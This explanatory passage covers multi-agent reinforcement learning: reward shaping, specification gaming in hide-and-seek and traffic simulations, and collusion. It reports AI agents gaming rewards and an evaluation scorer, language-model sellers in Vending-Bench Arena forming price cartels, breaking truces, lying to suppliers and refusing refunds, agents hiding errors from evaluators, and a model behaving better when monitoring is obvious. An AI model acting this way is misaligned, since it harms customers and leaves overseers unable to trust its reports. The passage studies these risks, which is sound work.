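However, the extra rewards can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that potential-based rewards affect a Q-learning agent in the same way as changing its initial estimates of how valuable each state is. Those estimates influence what the agent tries first, and so what the other agents experience and learn. If a single agent is certain to find the best policy eventually, badly chosen rewards of this kind only slow its learning, but several agents may settle permanently at a worse equilibrium.

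The test used a small simulated game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe option worth 9 points, or take both agents to a state where they get 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe and matching actions are both equilibria, but mismatching is not.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | To match, 100% of the time |
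| Potential that favours mismatching | To play safe |
| Direct bonus for mismatching | To mismatch |

The direct bonus gave 10 points for entering the state where actions must match and another 30 for mismatching there. Mismatching earned $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$, while matching earned $10 + 10 = 20$. Unlike the bad potential, the bonus made mismatching the highest-scoring behaviour.

The agents lost only one point from the bad potential, because playing safe was nearly as good as matching. The loss could be much larger at the hospital lift. In the version with fear but no greed, a bad potential could lead both robots to push in, which halves the number of medicines that arrive on time.

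The agents with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, while those with no extra reward took 29,000. An engineer who judged the extra reward by how quickly the agents settled would have kept it.

### Keeping the game or changing it

At the original lift, pushing in is the only equilibrium, and no potential-based reward can change that. The penalty of more than 2 points works because it isn't potential-based. A robot that pushes in never gets the lost points back, so the penalty changes which action is best.

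*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same distinction for the prisoner's dilemma. The guarantee for several agents holds only if each potential depends on the state and not on what the other agents do. Giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards makes cooperation the only equilibrium, but it also changes the game. The same change at the lift would make taking turns each robot's best response, whatever the other does.

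So potentials suit a designer who is happy with the equilibria and wants the agents to learn faster. If the equilibria are bad, the designer has to change the game, which brings risks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that arbitrary extra rewards for individual agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions. It also describes earlier work that combined potentials with difference rewards, which can speed up learning without changing the equilibria.

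More recent methods let the potentials change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) does this for cooperating agents with simulated or physical bodies, where the system keeps revising its estimate of each agent's contribution. The extra reward uses the old potential for the state an agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, and earlier work showed that this leaves the equilibria unchanged. *ARMS* (2026) generates extra rewards automatically and reports that more exploration makes agents less likely to settle early on poor behaviour.

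*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has used direct extra rewards, which lack the guarantee that potential-based rewards carry, while studies of potentials have mostly involved grid worlds or other simple systems. A designer who reads that a robot's training included reward shaping therefore shouldn't assume that the shaping carried this guarantee.

### Hide-and-seek

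Agents can also find unintended strategies when the reward is accurate and has no bonus for intermediate steps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulator at OpenAI. The arena had walls, boxes and two ramps, and agents could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward.

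No agent earned points for using an object. The objects became useful only because of what the other team had learned.

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
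| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth, which they called box surfing, relied on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along without touching the floor. If a seeker on top of a box held on to it while pushing, the box moved too. A physical robot couldn't move a box this way.

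Other exploits also depended on the physics. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers couldn't use it. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's post, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves into the air. Hiders ran away forever with a box only in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, according to the same summary.

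Competition probably led the agents to find more of these flaws. When one team found a strategy that worked, the other team's reward fell, and training pushed that team towards a new one. A lone agent that found a flaw that raised its reward would not have had this pressure to look for another.

Baker and colleagues point out that rewards are also a poor guide to what is happening in games like this. A team's score can stay level because nothing has changed or because both teams have improved equally. The hiders' score even kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all.

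A simpler or smaller experiment could have missed the exploits. With one agent per team and no interior walls, only two of the stages appeared. Training runs that used a quarter or less of the main run's data per update never reached the stage of moving the ramps out of reach. A hospital that tested two robots in an empty corridor might likewise miss exploits.

### When a penalty only delays the exploit

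Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the seekers earned points for collecting food and the hiders lost the same number. The seekers could not move for the first 100 of 200 steps. The researchers hoped the hiders would use this time to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

This fully satisfied the reward function, since trapped seekers collect no food. The rules caused the problem by letting one team handle the other while it couldn't respond. A similar problem could arise in a building shared by two companies' robots if one fleet stops for software updates while the other keeps moving. If the second fleet gains from having the corridors to itself, it could learn to park trolleys in front of the first fleet's chargers.

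The researchers tried different penalties for hiders that went too close to the walls, but the seekers still ended up in the corner.

| When hiders lost points for being near the walls | Training needed before they trapped the seekers |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion samples |

When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. The penalty made the exploit harder to learn, but the hiders still gained from it. If the researchers had stopped after 100 billion samples, they could have concluded that the strictest penalty worked. Preventing hiders from moving seekers would have dealt with the cause directly.

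Another variant shows a safer way to add an extra reward. The hiders could earn points for eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while every hider was out of sight. Five pellets could each add a point per step, compared with one point for hiding, but the hiders couldn't profit by giving up on hiding. They learned to build their shelter around the food. This condition prevents agents from collecting the bonus in place of the main goal, although it isn't potential-based shaping and doesn't guarantee that the old equilibria survive. At the hospital, a bonus for short routes could similarly apply only to robots that had completed their deliveries.

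### The car that stops merging

In hide-and-seek, the reward was accurate but the environment had flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a sound traffic simulator with a slightly wrong reward. A learned policy controlled a car joining a highway, and the other cars followed a fixed model of human driving. The researchers wanted short average journey times but rewarded the average speed of all the cars.

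Average speed and average journey time can rise together, even though the two measures sound almost interchangeable. Smaller neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that it never merged. The highway cars kept their speed and the average speed went up, but the average journey time rose a lot because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

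Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one more wants to join. If merging slows everyone to 27, the average speed is 27. If the car stops instead, the average is $(20 \times 30 + 0)/21 \approx 28.6$, so stopping scores better on average speed. Over a kilometre, every car takes about 37 seconds if the car merges. If it waits for ten minutes instead, the others take about 33 seconds each, but the average journey time for all 21 rises to 60 seconds.

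In general, if $n$ highway cars travel at speed $v$ and merging slows all the traffic by $d$, stopping gives the higher average whenever

$$d > \frac{v}{n+1}.$$

With 20 highway cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the reward is higher when a merging car is left stranded if letting it in would slow traffic by more than about 1.4 metres per second. With 100 cars, the threshold drops to 0.3, so a smaller disturbance is enough on a busier road.

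As the researchers increased the size of the network, the rewarded speed jumped at a certain point and performance on the real goal dropped sharply. They call this a phase transition. One likely reason is that merging and stopping are quite different behaviours. A car that merges hesitantly may disturb the traffic even more, so policies between the two would score worse than either. Researchers would then be unable to predict the jump from the gradual changes in smaller networks.

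Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments, which also included a game, an epidemic and blood sugar control. In five cases, more capable agents did worse on the real goal, and in four of those the change was abrupt. In most cases the faulty reward and the real goal were still strongly correlated, so a high correlation in early tests is weak evidence that a proxy reward is safe. But in the game, agents with larger networks flew more skilfully and did better on both the faulty reward and the real goal.

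Only one policy was learning in the traffic experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when every driver adapts. Rewarding average speed is still an important part of the problem, because a merging car rewarded for its own speed would get no reward for stopping and would try to merge. But cars that each maximise their own speed could push in, like the robots at the lift. Rewarding short journeys, with waiting time included, would address the problem of the stranded car more directly.

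### Loopholes between agents

Agents can also exploit the software that surrounds the environment. In early experiments with the StarCraft benchmark, without extra rewards for damage, the agents' reward rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought quite competently. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers fixed this by changing the boundary rules.

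Leaving out the shaping rewards therefore did not prevent exploitation, and it made this case harder to spot because the agents' team was winning battles. The reward measured whether the units won, but the researchers wanted to know whether the agents had learned to fight. A hospital could make the same mistake if its robots learned to leave difficult deliveries where nurses would finish them. The medicines would arrive on time, and the robots would look reliable in the records.

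Language models can cause similar trouble when one judges another's work. In a system called ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In one test, the first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The archive looked varied but was full of irrelevant code. The researchers solved this by removing the comments before passing the code to the second model.

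Dharna and colleagues describe this as deception. A simpler explanation may be that the first model, when asked for puzzles involving particular skills, described what the system requested but failed to write it. The archive would have been equally useless under both explanations, and the same repair would have worked.

Newer training methods may make exploits more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models with this training exploited flaws in their tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models without this training struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. The tests involved single agents, so they don't show how often such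 models would exploit one another.

In PAIRED, a training method that Dharna and colleagues also describe, one agent sets tasks for two others, a "protagonist" and an "antagonist". The task-setter and the antagonist earn more when the antagonist outscores the protagonist, and the protagonist earns more when the gap between their scores is small. The designers wanted this setup to produce tasks that were hard for the protagonist but possible, since the antagonist had to succeed at them.

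When researchers tried this on a robot-control problem, the task-setter could change the forces on a robot's joints during each attempt. It appeared to recognise which agent it was facing, and it applied much stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. The two agents may have moved differently, and the antagonist may even have helped by returning to positions that the task-setter could recognise. The task-setter couldn't favour either agent in this way if it had to fix the forces before each attempt and use the same ones for both.

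## Agents that cooperate against the people they serve

The hospital benefited when the robots stopped getting in each other's way at the lift. But in PAIRED, the task-setter and the antagonist cooperated too closely, so the researchers didn't get the tasks they wanted.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that raises their rewards at the expense of the people they serve or deal with. The risk is greatest when those people also supply the reward, such as customers who pay or evaluators who give ratings. The agents' best joint policy may then be to overcharge the customers or mislead the evaluators.

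### Two delivery companies and one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys 100 deliveries a day from two companies, and each company uses a program to set its price. Each delivery costs the company 1, and the program can set the price at 3 or 4. The hospital buys from the cheaper company and splits its orders evenly if the prices are equal. Each program's reward is its company's profit.

| | B charges 3 | B charges 4 |
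|---|---|---|
| **A charges 3** | A earns 100, B earns 100; hospital pays 300 | A earns 200, B earns 0; hospital pays 300 |
| **A charges 4** | A earns 0, B earns 200; hospital pays 300 | A earns 150, B earns 150; hospital pays 400 |

Each program earns more by charging 3, whatever the other does. It earns 200 instead of 150 if the other charges 4, and 100 instead of 0 if the other charges 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the lift, but here the hospital benefits when the programs act selfishly. If they cooperate by both charging 4, the hospital pays 100 more for the same deliveries. A team reward would make matters worse here, because the programs' joint profit is highest when both charge 4.

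The programs meet every day, so high prices can also be an equilibrium. Suppose both charge 4 until one undercuts the other, after which both always charge 3. With $n$ companies sharing the orders, each earns $300/n$ a day from high prices, 200 on the day it undercuts, and $200/n$ a day afterwards. If training weights each day $\gamma$ times as heavily as the one before, undercutting doesn't pay when

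$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{100}{n} \;\ge\; 200 - \frac{300}{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{2n-3}{2n-2}.$$

To sustain high prices, two companies need a $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, four need 0.83 and ten need 0.94. More competitors make high prices harder to sustain, but programs that give enough weight to future rewards could still sustain them with ten companies.

### Pricing programs that learn to overcharge

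Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed that learning agents may never find such an equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would find one. In a simulated market, two Q-learning programs sold similar products. Each round, a program chose one of 15 prices, with only the prices both had charged in the previous round as input. Its reward was its own profit. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

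Each product cost 1 to supply. The equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47, and the price that would maximise the two programs' joint profit was about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion by

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint maximum. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means full collusion. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9, with 0.85 in a representative setting. If both charge the same price, 0.85 corresponds to a price of roughly 1.77, so the mark-up over cost rises from 47 to 77 percent.

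The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both prices stayed low for a few rounds before gradually returning to roughly the old level. The first program usually lost more in this price war than it had gained by undercutting.

A short punishment can work. In the hospital example, undercutting gains 50. With $\gamma = 0.95$, one day of low prices afterwards costs the undercutter 47.5 and two days cost 92.6, so two days are enough to deter undercutting.

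The punishment is important evidence of cooperation, because programs that charged too much only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable would have no reason to answer a rival's price cut with a price war. Prices also fell towards the competitive level when the programs gave little weight to later profits, as we would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping them high. The score dropped to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

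### Slow learning and special conditions

In the representative setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, and still about 19 months at one a minute, and customers and costs would have to stay much the same throughout. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its actual rivals would differ from the simulated ones.

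The simulated market was also unusually simple, with few prices, mostly stable conditions and the same learning algorithm on both sides. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

The objection about speed is weaker for language models, because they can reason about prices before they enter a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, again in a simulation. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

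Deployed systems also provide some evidence. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. If the software had just helped each station understand its customers, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and they couldn't see whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

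### A market where agents can write to each other

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena can propose an understanding by email, so they don't need to reach one without communicating. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built the Arena as a competitive version of its single-agent test, *Vending-Bench 2*. In that test, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and answers customers.

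In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. They know that their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. An agent can report a rival to the management. In the July 2026 games, the management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

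Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the agents' goal as maximising the money balance over time, while TechRepublic reports an instruction to make more money than the other models. These goals create different incentives. An agent trying to build a large balance gains from a price agreement that everyone keeps. An agent trying only to finish first gains nothing if all the balances rise equally, but it can get ahead by agreeing to a high price and then undercutting it.

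### Price agreements by model

In an early case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The table shows what later models did, based on Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic makes Fable 5 and the Opus models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and xAI makes Grok.

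| Model | Arena games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5 | Started every one |
| Opus 4.8 | The same 5 | Accepted invitations |
| GPT-5.5 | The same 5 | Never accepted |
| Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | None; considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | The same 4 | None |

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time.

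Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. This explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

Some agents explicitly threaten punishment. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to develop such a threat, but a language model can write one in a single email.

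Colluding didn't guarantee success. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and still finished behind both rivals.

### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

The July games included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia describes how the first cartel collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, when a bottle cost $1.50 to buy. Once the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked for its rival to be penalised or disqualified.

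The incentive to undercut was strong because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If customers buy 30 bottles a day and three machines split the sales equally at the agreed price, each machine earns $10 \times 0.65 = 6.50$ dollars a day. A machine that charges one cent less could earn up to $30 \times 0.64 = 19.20$ dollars a day until the others respond.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A rival couldn't rely on Opus 5, but the broken truces are weak evidence of harm to customers. Customers pay less when a price agreement fails, so a seller that always kept its agreements with the cartel would have been worse for them.

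The refunds are clearer evidence of harm. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total over its six Arena runs. At one point it decided to leave refund requests unanswered because it saw no clear penalty for this and would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes). GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished first. If that amount also covers six runs, it comes to about $109 a run, roughly 1.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance. Treating customers fairly would have cost Opus 5 little, but the score did not reward it.

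### Solo and Arena balances

Several reports mix up the two tests. TechRepublic, for example, presents $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance when competing, but that is its average from running a machine alone. TechFeed puts Opus 5's balance in the Arena at about $7,000.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 (July) |
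| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |

Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone, but slightly worse when they played against each other. Collusion can't explain Opus 5's record solo balance, because it played without rivals. Arena balances from different months are hard to compare because each depends on who else was playing.

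The three September machines made no price agreements and ended with about $26,600 combined. The July machines ended with about $17,600, including Kimi K3's $3,200, although at least one of them took part in cartels in every game. Part of the difference presumably comes from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion lowers profits, but it does show that agents in this market can earn well without colluding.

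The September models still exploited other people. All three lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds. In one email, Opus 5.5 listed prices that it claimed a previous distributor had charged. It had calculated them by multiplying the prices it really paid by about 0.79. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only when the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest solo balance, at $15,515.

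### What a simulation can tell us about deployment

Many of the models realised they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated too. A person who bluffs at cards may be honest at work, so one could argue that these games are weak evidence of how the models would behave in real shops.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, disagrees. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do. Inc. Russia also reports the researchers' warning that the test provides individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

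Knowing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might include, and it declined one price agreement because it was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions mostly because it feared the consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about honesty and integrity.

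If that reading is right, Opus 4.8's milder behaviour depends on its surroundings. It might collude less in a real market, where competition law applies, and more in a building where nobody checks. The reasoning a model writes down may not be the cause of what it does, however. Opus 4.8 was also a weaker seller in general. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, so some of its restraint may have come from poor strategy.

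Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a similar deal as market stabilisation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, which is not necessarily the most harmful kind. If so, a test with obvious monitoring could make the model look safer than it is.

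Trials in real shops have so far provided little evidence about cartels, because rival AI sellers weren't competing for the same customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. These trials are still useful for finding other kinds of misbehaviour.

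### Hiding mistakes from an evaluator

Agents can also work together against an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly out of interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

When a person evaluates agents, the agents may gain by controlling what that person sees. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) gives an example with a single agent that installs software. A person compares two attempts that both contain an error, but the agent hides the error in one of them. The person prefers that attempt, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

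Two agents that share a reward can earn more by hiding a problem from the person they serve. Suppose one hospital robot carries vaccines, another checks that they stayed cold, and both are rewarded with a nurse's rating of the delivery. She gives 10 points if she hears of no problem, 2 if the checker reports one, and 0 if she later discovers one that it didn't report. If she discovers hidden problems with probability $q$, the robots average $10(1-q)$ points when the checker stays silent about a problem. They therefore earn more from silence than from reporting if she discovers fewer than 80 percent of hidden problems. Rewarding the checker separately for every problem that the nurse confirms would remove its reason to stay silent.

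### Influencing what another agent learns

An agent can also gain by changing the feedback that someone else's agent receives. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) considers people who act alongside AI assistants. Each assistant has to learn its reward function by interacting with people. That function determines its behaviour, so another agent can influence the behaviour by influencing the feedback.

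Suppose robot B belongs to another company and learns from a nurse's ratings whether it should push in at the lift. Robot A always pushes in, which earns it 4 points a shift if B does the same and 8 if B takes turns. A therefore gains 4 points in every shift after B has learned to give way. If influencing the nurse costs A $k$ points once and the lesson lasts for $T$ shifts, the manipulation pays whenever

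$$k < 4T.$$

A might brake sharply and sound an alarm whenever B approaches while the nurse is watching. B then looks aggressive, and the nurse, honestly reporting what she saw, gives it a low rating. B's records would look fine because nobody has tampered with its software and it follows the reward function it has learned, but the patients it serves wait longer for their medicines.

Here the influence passes through a person who doesn't know she is delivering it, whereas the bonuses that Yang and colleagues' agents gave each other went directly into the recipient's reward.

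Ward and colleagues propose a "shared value prior" as a remedy. Each agent starts by assuming that different people want similar things. A can then learn something about its own principal's wishes by observing B and its nurse, so A has a reason not to distort their behaviour.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in a comment on Ward's 2022 post about the paper. He argued that once an agent has learned as much as it can about its reward, it has nothing more to learn from the other people's behaviour, and the incentive to manipulate them returns. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. The assumption could easily fail at the hospital, because surgical staff and laundry staff may want quite different things from a robot at the lift.

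People can also distort feedback on purpose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to steer a shared policy their own way. It shows that with existing methods, even one such person can push the policy arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. A method can remove the incentive to misreport, but in the worst case its result is $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of people giving feedback. If five wards train one delivery robot, they could lose up to four-fifths of the benefit by ruling out this manipulation.

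## How dependence on robots turns a bad incentive into harm

A robot that pushes in at the lift does little harm if a nurse can easily carry the medicines upstairs herself. The harm grows as carrying them becomes harder. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses the extreme case, in which people can't step in at all. Each person (the "principal") has one agent, and only the agents choose actions, but the outcome affects the principals.

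### Two faithful cars

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same route, each car loses 3 points to congestion on the motorway, or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each passenger wants exactly what the points measure, so both cars are faithful.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
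|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3 and 3; average 3 | 6 and 2; average 4 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2 and 6; average 4 | 0 and 0; average 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it and 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both cars therefore take the motorway and their passengers average 3, although they would average 4 if only one car took it.

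This case differs from the lift, where both robots would have done better by taking turns. On a single trip, the passenger sent along the beach gets 2 instead of 3 and can fairly complain. If the cars travel every day and alternate, each passenger averages 4. But neither passenger can get this result by demanding a more obedient car, because both cars already do what their passengers want.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore separate control, which concerns an agent and its own principal, from cooperation, which concerns how agents deal with each other. Either can fail because of what the parties want (alignment) or what they can do (capability).

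| | Failure of alignment | Failure of capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the motorway though its passenger prefers the beach | A car miscalculates and takes the worse route |
| **Cooperation** | Both cars want the motorway to themselves | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid a jam |

Sometimes better control also removes the conflict. If one passenger rates the beach road at 6 points and the motorway at 2, a car that follows those preferences takes the beach road. The other car then has the motorway to itself, and both passengers get 6 points.

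Even agents that succeed on all four counts can favour the wrong person. Suppose one ward's robot gets 10 points per delivery and another ward's robot gets 1. Both serve their wards faithfully, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change what a robot prefers. But if they cooperate to maximise their total points, they will give up nine deliveries to the second ward for one more to the first. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect control and cooperation guarantee the best average outcome for the principals only if the agents' scoring scales match the principals' own.

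### How much faithful agents can lose

To compare losses across games, Sourbut and colleagues divide the loss by the range of possible welfare:

$$L = \frac{w_\star - w(\sigma)}{w_+ - w_-}.$$

Here $w_\star$ is the best average the principals could reach, and $w(\sigma)$ is the average that the agents' policies give them. The ideal $w_+$ is the average if every principal could have their favourite outcome at once, and $w_-$ is the average if they all had their least favourite. For the two cars, $L$ is $(4-3)/(6-0)$, or about 0.17. For the robots at the lift, $L$ is $(6-4)/(8-3) = 0.4$ if we treat their points as their principals' welfare.

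Their lemma shows that $L$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, even with two agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium, when both agents are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their principals. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. The following payoffs have the properties it needs for any small positive $x$.

| | B cooperates | B is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Each gets $1 - x/2$ | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
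| **A is selfish** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | Each gets $x/2$ |

Each agent gains $x/2$ by being selfish, whatever the other does, so both are selfish and each ends up with $x/2$. The principals lose $1-x$ of the range. With $x = 0.02$, each agent gains only 0.01 by being selfish, but the principals lose 98 percent of the range. A designer who measured the incentive and found it tiny could easily conclude that it was harmless.

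The loss is a share of the range, so the lemma doesn't mean that two cars on a small errand can cause unlimited damage. It also doesn't imply that such games are common. When Sourbut and colleagues generated random games, 25 at each setting, the principals' average welfare rose with each kind of alignment and capability. They also show that in some games, fully rational agents reach the ideal outcome, while agents that fall only slightly short of their best responses can end up near the worst one, which is a concern for anyone who relies on nearly perfect agents. They add that many games are much more robust to small mistakes.

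### When people can take the job back

The model assumes that principals delegate completely. Real principals can often take a job back, which limits their losses. People depend on an agent when they have arranged their work or safety around it and cannot quickly do without it. The more they depend on their agents, the better the assumption fits.

Suppose the hospital's two robots have learned to push in at the lift, so that 5 medicines arrive on time instead of 10. The hospital can keep using the robots or have staff carry the medicines.

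| Medicines staff could deliver on time | Better choice | Medicines late because of the clash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Staff take over | 2 |
| 6 | Staff take over | 4 |
| 4 | Keep the robots | 5 |

The robots behave identically in all three rows. In the last row, the hospital loses the most and also has the weakest bargaining position, because it can't credibly threaten to switch the robots off until the supplier repairs them. (Staff who carry medicines are also not doing their usual work, so the real losses in the first two rows are larger than the table suggests.)

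A hospital can move gradually from the first row to the last without anyone deciding to. It might cut the porters' hours, store medicines where only robots can conveniently reach them, or stop teaching new staff the delivery round. Each change saves money while the robots work well.

### Trusting a robot too far

People may also follow a robot when they have a better option. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested this with a physical robot and a staged fire. The robot first guided each of 26 participants through a building, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off an alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to guide the participants out. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible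 exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The results are striking, but the study is small. Participants who suspected that the fire was staged risked nothing by following the robot, and a person in a smoky corridor could reasonably assume that a guide robot was leading them to an exit they hadn't seen. Nurses who see the same robot make mistakes every week may well be more sceptical.

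Overtrust can change what a robot gains from misbehaving, as well as let its mistakes through. The two vaccine robots that share a nurse's rating gain by hiding a problem only if she discovers fewer than 80 percent of hidden problems. While she checks carefully and finds 90 percent, they do better by reporting problems. But if months of good service persuade her to check less and she finds only half, hiding problems becomes the better choice for the robots.

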